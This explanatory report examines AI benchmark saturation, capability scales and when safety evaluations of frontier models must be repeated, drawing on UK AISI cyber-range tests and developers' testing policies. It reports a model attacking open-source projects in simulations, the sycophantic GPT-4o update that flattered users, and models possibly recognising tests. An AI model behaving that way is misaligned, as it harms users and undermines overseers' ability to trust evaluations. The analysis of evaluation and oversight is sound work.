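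A reader who saw only those numbers might conclude that progress had almost stopped. But scores near a ceiling flatten even when ability keeps rising steadily. Suppose a model's expected score follows a logistic curve, where C is the model's capability and D is the difficulty of the test:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(C − D))

A model whose capability C equals the test's difficulty D scores 50%. One more unit of capability raises the score to 73%, a gain of 23 points. If the model is already three units above the test's difficulty, one more unit raises its score only from 95% to 98%. On a test of 41 problems, that is about one more problem solved, a gain that luck could easily hide or reverse. A ceiling therefore makes progress look slower and makes the order of the best models close to arbitrary.

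Unlike a benchmark score, the time horizon is extrapolated from a fitted curve, so it can keep rising after a model reaches the test's ceiling. The estimate can then become very large and uncertain, as it did with Opus 4.6, and a chart that omits the confidence intervals may suggest a leap that the task results cannot confirm.

### Harder items and linked scales

The obvious remedy is to write harder items, but calibrating them is slow because timing one person on a 40-hour task takes a working week and many attempts fail. In METR's own analysis, 80% of the researchers' estimates were within a factor of four of the true human time, so an estimate can be far off. The longest tasks in a suite are also likely to include many whose length was overestimated, which inflates the horizons of the best models.

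Epoch has gone further with FrontierMath: Open Problems, a collection of unsolved research questions. It has no answer key to leak, and specialist mathematicians and purpose-built software check the proposed solutions. But nobody knows beforehand how hard an unsolved problem is, so it is difficult to build a capability scale from the number of problems solved. A problem also stops being a useful test once its solution is published.

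Another approach is to link many tests, so that new ones can replace those that saturate. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines 41 benchmarks, using a method from educational testing that can compare students who sat different exams. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the statistical model behind the index. This model estimates every AI system's capability and every benchmark's difficulty on one scale. It resembles the formula above but adds a parameter for how steeply scores rise on each benchmark. Epoch AI notes that a benchmark with a steep curve separates systems well but only over a narrow range, so it saturates quickly.

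An invented example shows how the linking works. Model A scores 50% on an old test and model B scores 88%. On a newer test, B scores 12% and model C scores 50%. By the simple formula, B is two units above A, and C is two units above B. C is therefore four units above A, though they never took the same test. C should score about 98% on the old test.

The chained comparison depends on accurate scores for the models that link the tests. If B had memorised part of the old test and would otherwise have scored only 73%, it should be one unit above A, and C should be three units above A instead of four. With 41 benchmarks and many models, a single inflated score matters less, but widespread leakage would still distort the scale.

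A single scale also hides differences in what models are good at. In Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, GPT-6 Astra has the highest overall index at 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. Astra scores a record 170 on mathematics, but it scores 164 on software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scores 167. The overall ranking would therefore mislead a company looking for a programming model.

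*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* raises the more basic objection that no existing measure has equal steps, as a thermometer does. If a one-point gain can be a small improvement at one level and a large one at another, a straight or upward-curving line does not establish that progress is steady or accelerating. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found an example in METR's data, where tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes hardly get harder for AI systems as they get longer. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

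### Open-ended work

Tests are harder for models to outgrow when the tasks have no single checkable answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that, for its November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers considered none of the resulting evaluations useful. The models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch sets for an employee.

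These results show that a model can saturate a benchmark without being able to do the whole job. But open-ended tests need expert judges, who are slow and may disagree, and outsiders can't easily repeat a test built on one organisation's work. A test also can't rank models if they all fail it, just as it can't if they all pass. If "useful" is the only grade, every model fails METR's evaluation-design task.

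Comparisons with real work also depend on whose completion times are used. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that 80% time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as those OpenAI finds in its internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. Real work is messier than METR's tasks, which probably explains much of the gap. But METR's times come from people new to a project, and Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. If the companies' figures reflect the time of their own experienced staff, this difference could also explain a large part of the gap.

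Testers can also measure how much a model helps a person. In METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Runs with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what runs with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. This design can show a difference between two models even if both would pass an ordinary test. But each comparison takes many hours of skilled people's time, and the pilot covered only one task. The program's speed presumably also has a limit, and once every participant gets close to it, the task will no longer distinguish the models.

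## Safety evaluations and when they must be repeated

Developers and government institutes test models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks, and use the results to decide who may use a model and with what safeguards. A finding that a model lacks such an ability applies only to the model, tools and computing budget that the testers used, yet people may rely on it for months. In 2026, tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, showed how quickly these findings expire. In April, a model completed the institute's small simulated company network for the first time. By December, two models had solved the institute's hardest simulated network in every completed run.

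### From a small network to a hardened one

AISI tests models on simulated networks called cyber ranges, where a model has to plan and carry out a whole attack without human help. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a small and weakly defended company network. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a person about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16.

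AISI then built harder ranges. It spent five months on Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research. The security firm SpecterOps helped to build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Unlike the earlier ranges, Zero Energy has no weak route planted for models to find. The table combines results from AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) with those from April and May, the latter as quoted in Shah's *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (2026).

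| Range | Model | Reported in 2026 | Complete solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | April | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | May | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | May | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | December | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | December | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 12 of 12 |

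(An unrelated fault cut short a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra.)

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per solution, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The five hours in the title is the time of the fastest run.

Twelve successes in a row are fairly strong evidence of reliability, because a model with a true success rate below about 0.78 would achieve this less than 5% of the time (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). Mythos Preview's improvement on The Last Ones is less certain, because two equally good checkpoints would show a gap as large as 3 against 6 by chance more than a third of the time. But the newer checkpoint also completed Cooling Tower, a range focused on industrial control systems, which no model had done before.

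The jump from GPT-5.6 Sol's total failure to GPT-6 Astra's total success makes the underlying improvement look more abrupt than it probably was. A model completes a range only if it gets through every stage. Suppose it succeeds at each of 32 independent steps with probability s. Then

chance of completing the range = s³²

With s = 0.90, the chance of success is about 3%, and with s = 0.99 it is about 72%. Real attacks are less rigid, since a model can retry a failed step, but a modest gain in reliability can still make an attack likely to succeed when it would otherwise almost certainly fail.

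Other tests of the same two models show a large but less extreme difference. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives success rates on FrontierCyber, a set of security challenges on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra had a higher success rate than GPT-5.6 Sol on easy challenges (63% versus 14%), medium ones (30% versus 15%) and hard ones (39% versus 17%). Neither model solved any challenge in the top category.

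### What the results mean for real networks

AISI tested all three OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards switched off. The results therefore show what the models could do for someone who had bypassed those safeguards, not what an ordinary customer could get from the public versions. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter protections and extra vetting for people who want broader access, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

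Zero Energy had automated security controls but no security team watching for intruders. An attack typically took 15 hours, and in a real company, staff might notice it in that time and shut the attacker out. The test provides no evidence on whether the models could avoid detection or keep their access once someone responded.

A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended. They had no login credentials, but in effect they began like an attacker who already has a foothold. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version of the range. Until then, the result is evidence of how well the models move through a network, but it provides little evidence of whether they can get into one from outside.

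Other features of the range could make it harder or easier than a real network. It is smaller than most corporate networks and has no cloud systems or real users, so there are fewer ways in but also less to search. The models had no internet access, which a real attacker would have. AISI considers the results a minimum estimate of the models' abilities, because solving the range shows that a model can do at least that much.

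An attacker with a foothold, a few hundred dollars and no help from human experts may still be able to compromise a well-designed network that nobody is watching. Less protected organisations are already at risk from weaker AI systems. In November, the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers exploited familiar weaknesses with hacking software written for legitimate security testing and either cheap open models or illegally resold access to hosted ones.

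### A new model appears

Safety findings most obviously go out of date when a new model replaces the one tested. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy are still a valid result for that model at the budget AISI gave it, but they cannot be used to predict how GPT-6 Astra would perform.

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026. On August 7, after a few days of internal tests on the model that became GPT-6 Astra, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of cyber ability, the higher of two thresholds in its safety policy. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines the lower threshold, "High", as an ability that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" as one that could introduce unprecedented new routes. AISI's December results supported the Critical rating for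 both Astra models.

A new model may also need a new test. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a cyber benchmark, but only 39.0% on a version that OpenAI rebuilt with software flaws from the previous three months. As with the contest problems, memorisation may not explain the whole gap, but the gap could not have been predicted from the first score.

Testers can't safely assume that the next model will be only slightly better than the last. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. It also lists the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes. If so, a finding of good behaviour might not hold even for the same model in ordinary use.

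### The same model gets better tools or a larger budget

A model's abilities can also grow while its weights stay the same. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., 2023) reviews improvements from better prompts, access to tools, programs that organise a model's work into steps, and methods of choosing the best of several answers. It also covers fine-tuning on better data, which changes the weights but takes little compute.

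To compare these methods, they used the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement without the method:

compute-equivalent gain = C₂ / C₁

Here C₁ is the training compute of the improved model and C₂ is the training compute an unimproved model would need to match it. If a model with a search tool does as well as a model trained with five times as much compute, the gain from the tool is 5. Most of the methods gave gains of more than 5 on the relevant benchmarks, and some gave more than 20. Fine-tuning for these improvements typically used less than 1% of the original training compute.

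These figures describe models from 2023 and earlier, and a gain on one benchmark may not carry over to another. Developers now build many of these methods into their products, so adding them again would presumably help less. But newer results still show gains. GPT-6 Astra, for example, scored much higher on ARC-AGI-3 with the adapted setup.

In its April tests, AISI gave Mythos Preview up to 100 million tokens per attempt. The model was still making progress at that limit, and AISI expected further improvement with a larger budget. Similarly, GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved Zero Energy with more time, more tokens or different prompts. An evaluation that finds a model unable to do a task should therefore always state the computing budget, because computing power becomes cheaper and an attacker can spend more than the testers did.

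An attacker can also make more attempts. In an invented example, a model succeeds in 5% of its attempts at a dangerous task. The chance that it fails ten test runs in a row is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

so a tester with ten runs would more often than not see no success at all. Someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 99.4% chance of at least one. Ten failures are reassuring only if a would-be attacker can afford few attempts or if the first failures would alert the defenders.

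Outsiders make some of these improvements after a model's release. The attackers described by the NCSC combined existing models with freely available software that organises an attack. A developer who monitors only its own updates could miss such improvements.

### The deployment changes

A result can also become outdated when a company gives a model to new users, grants it new permissions or changes its instructions. Suppose testers find that a customer service chatbot refuses harmful requests. If the company later lets it delete files and send emails, those refusals are little evidence of how it will use its new permissions.

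OpenAI offers approved security professionals a version of GPT-6.2 Astra that refuses fewer cyber requests than the public version, and monitors how they use it. Tests of how often the public version refuses do not apply to the less restricted one. Its safety depends more on whom OpenAI approves and how well the monitoring works, and both can change without any change to the model.

Findings about a model's behaviour are especially sensitive to the situation in which testers place it. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and stays within its authorised limits more reliably. In AISI simulations involving no real systems, the same model attacked open-source software projects in 29.2% of cases (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*).

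Both findings can be correct. OpenAI compared its new model with an older one, while AISI measured how often one kind of misbehaviour occurred in its own simulations, so neither result is a general rate of misbehaviour. The AISI result is more relevant to a company that plans to use the model as an agent with access to shared code. A company that uses it to summarise documents may learn little from either result.

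### The GPT-4o update that passed its tests

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong.

OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial on its own. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can sometimes favor agreeable answers. OpenAI concluded that the combined changes had weakened the main signal limiting sycophancy. In some cases, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made the effect worse.

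The offline tests, which developers run on fixed sets of prompts before release, generally looked good. OpenAI also gave the update to a small share of users, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the positive numbers. None of its release tests specifically measured sycophancy.

OpenAI began the rollout on April 24 and completed it the next day. By April 27, it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. That night, the company changed the system prompt to limit the problem, and on April 28 it started restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

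The old evaluation no longer applied because the model had changed, and OpenAI evaluated the new version. Repeating the tests did not help because they did not cover the behaviour that had changed. The small user trial could not make up for this gap, since user approval was part of what the update had overemphasised. A retest after an update therefore needs some open-ended examination as well as the old questions.

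OpenAI afterwards promised to treat behavioural problems as a reason to block a release, even when its metrics looked good, and to give more weight to testers' impressions. For GPT-6 Astra, it checked that tricks that had got around safeguards in earlier testing periods no longer worked, and also ran new automated attacks.

### What the companies' policies require

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a policy on when to test models for dangerous abilities. All three have changed their rules on repeating the tests, mostly by replacing fixed numbers with broader descriptions.

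The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required new tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for more efficient methods. It also required tests every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and tools. Anthropic aimed to set the warning level a factor of six in effective compute below the dangerous level. If a model tested just under the warning level and its effective compute then grew fourfold before the next test, it would still be a factor of 1.5 (6/4) below the dangerous level.

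That margin is small compared with the gains Davidson and colleagues found. A new method with a fivefold gain would use up most of the sixfold buffer by itself. If that gain multiplied with fourfold growth in training compute, the total increase would be twentyfold.

Anthropic also found the buffer hard to apply. In its review of the policy's first year, Anthropic (2026) reports that one set of tests was not designed around the sixfold buffer because existing methods could not confidently predict capabilities that far ahead. Some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step. Another round finished three days after the three-month limit, and the extra time improved the tests.

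Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* lengthened the interval between assessments to six months in version 2.0, from October 2024. Version 2.2 (2025) requires a comprehensive assessment if a model is at least four times ahead of the last comprehensively assessed model in effective compute on automated tests in risky areas, or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation have accumulated. The policy counts these improvements in calendar time because Anthropic had no better measure of their effect. Instead of applying a numerical buffer, Anthropic must judge whether the model would stay below the dangerous level, barring surprising advances in widely available improvements.

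Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 as version 3.0. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers all publicly deployed models and internal models that could pose significantly greater risks. The summary *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)* adds that if a new model is significantly more capable than those in the last report, Anthropic must publish a discussion of how the new model changes the risks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect on July 8. It was the fifth version in less than five months, so anyone comparing two findings has to check which rules applied to each.

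OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled or a major algorithmic breakthrough occurred. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced the compute threshold with descriptions of the cases it covers. It covers new frontier models that OpenAI plans to release, agents that greatly extend what its systems can do, and updates with unexpectedly large gains. It also covers significant changes in how people can use an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it. In August 2026, OpenAI said it would revise the framework again.

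In its first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Instead of these intervals, the February 2025 version has an alert threshold for each test, set low enough to give warning if a model might reach a dangerous level before the next round of tests. If progress speeds up, the company may test more often or lower the threshold.

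### The European code

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is voluntary, but developers can follow it to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* publicly summarizes the safety framework the company keeps under the code.

The code requires developers of the most advanced models to carry out a full risk assessment before release. They must also run lighter tests at trigger points they choose in advance, such as a certain amount of training compute, a stage of development or a change in who has access.

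A developer must update its report on a released model if there is good reason to think the case for accepting the risks no longer holds. The code's examples include further training, new tools, more computing power for each answer, a change in how people use the model, and new evidence that the original tests were flawed. If the developer makes the change deliberately, it must complete a new assessment before releasing it. For its most capable models, the developer must also provide an updated report at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when a more capable model will replace the current one within a month.

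The safety margin in the code has to allow for later improvements in the model, tests that failed to bring out its full ability, and safeguards that may work less well than expected. The code does not give the margin as a number.

| Policy | Changes that call for a new assessment | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Fourfold growth in effective compute | 3 months |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Fourfold growth in effective compute | 6 months of accumulated improvements |
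| Anthropic, 2026 | A significantly more capable model | A report every 3 to 6 months |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Twofold growth in effective compute, or a major breakthrough | None |
| OpenAI, 2025 | A new frontier model, an unexpected jump or a significant change in deployment | None |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | Sixfold growth in effective compute | 3 months of fine-tuning progress |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Faster progress may lead to earlier tests | Periodic, without a figure |
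| EU code, 2025 | A material change in the model, its use or the evidence | 6 months for the most capable models, with exceptions |

### Fixed dates or responses to change

A fixed testing interval is easy for outsiders to check, and a company cannot postpone a test by deciding that nothing important has changed. Regular tests also catch gradual improvements, such as better prompts and tools made by outsiders, which no single event would reveal. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a commentary, criticises version 2.0 on these grounds, arguing that a promise to test "routinely" is too vague and that Anthropic should commit to a comprehensive assessment at least every six months.

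The right length of the interval depends on how fast abilities grow. In November 2025, AISI estimated that cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened this to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend. If d is the doubling time in months, capabilities grow over an interval of t months by a factor of

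2^(t/d)

In six months, a capability grows by a factor of about 1.7 if it doubles every eight months and about 2.4 if it doubles every 4.7 months. If a developer's best model is at half the dangerous level today, its best model in six months would still be below that level at the slower pace but above it at the faster one. An interval between evaluations that was safe when a company adopted its policy may therefore be too long a few months later if progress speeds up.

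Even a short interval between reports can leave a new model uncovered. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* objects that Anthropic's schedule of Risk Reports every three to six months does not match the release dates of new models, though it adds that other reports partly fill the gap. Without those other reports, a model released the day after a Risk Report could be in use for months before the next one.

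Triggers tied to change avoid this problem and save developers from retesting models that have stayed the same. But somebody has to notice the change and decide that it is important enough to require a new test. A rule that requires testing when a model is "significantly more capable" is partly circular, since the developer has to test the model to find out. The developer also makes this judgement itself, and may lose money if it finds that the model is significantly more capable.

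Frequent testing can take time away from making the tests more thorough, as it did for Anthropic's teams on a three-month schedule. A hurried test is also more likely to miss an ability the model has, so doubling the number of tests could make the findings less reliable.

Running an existing test, though, can be cheap and quick. GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve runs on Zero Energy would have come to about $2,000 in model use at the median cost. AISI did the testing from November 10 to 13, whereas building the range had taken five months. A developer can therefore rerun existing tests after every substantial update, but new tests and careful study of the results take much longer.

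Acting on a bad result can cost far more than the test. After the preliminary findings about Astra and a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) mentions "great cost and delays" from the new security requirements. Monitoring alone adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. These expenses give a company a reason to test early, before it has built its plans around a model, but also an incentive to test less often.

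Testing a highly capable model can be risky, because the model has to run with tools before anyone knows exactly what it can do. OpenAI now requires strict isolation for work with Astra, including evaluations, and in August many of these tasks still lacked secure environments. A rule requiring an immediate retest could force a company in this position to choose between missing the deadline and testing unsafely.

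The best arrangement is probably to run quick tests before every substantial change, and a full assessment whenever those tests or outside evidence give cause for concern, or by a set deadline if neither does. The EU code comes closest to this. Its main weakness is that developers choose many of the trigger points themselves, so its effectiveness depends heavily on whether the authorities question those choices.

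Retesting is also useful only if someone can act on the result. OpenAI could restore the old GPT-4o in about a day because the model ran on computers under its control. A developer that releases a model's weights for download cannot recall them, though it can still warn people if later tests find a problem. Testing before that kind of release therefore has to leave a margin for tools, prompts and fine-tuning that do not exist yet.
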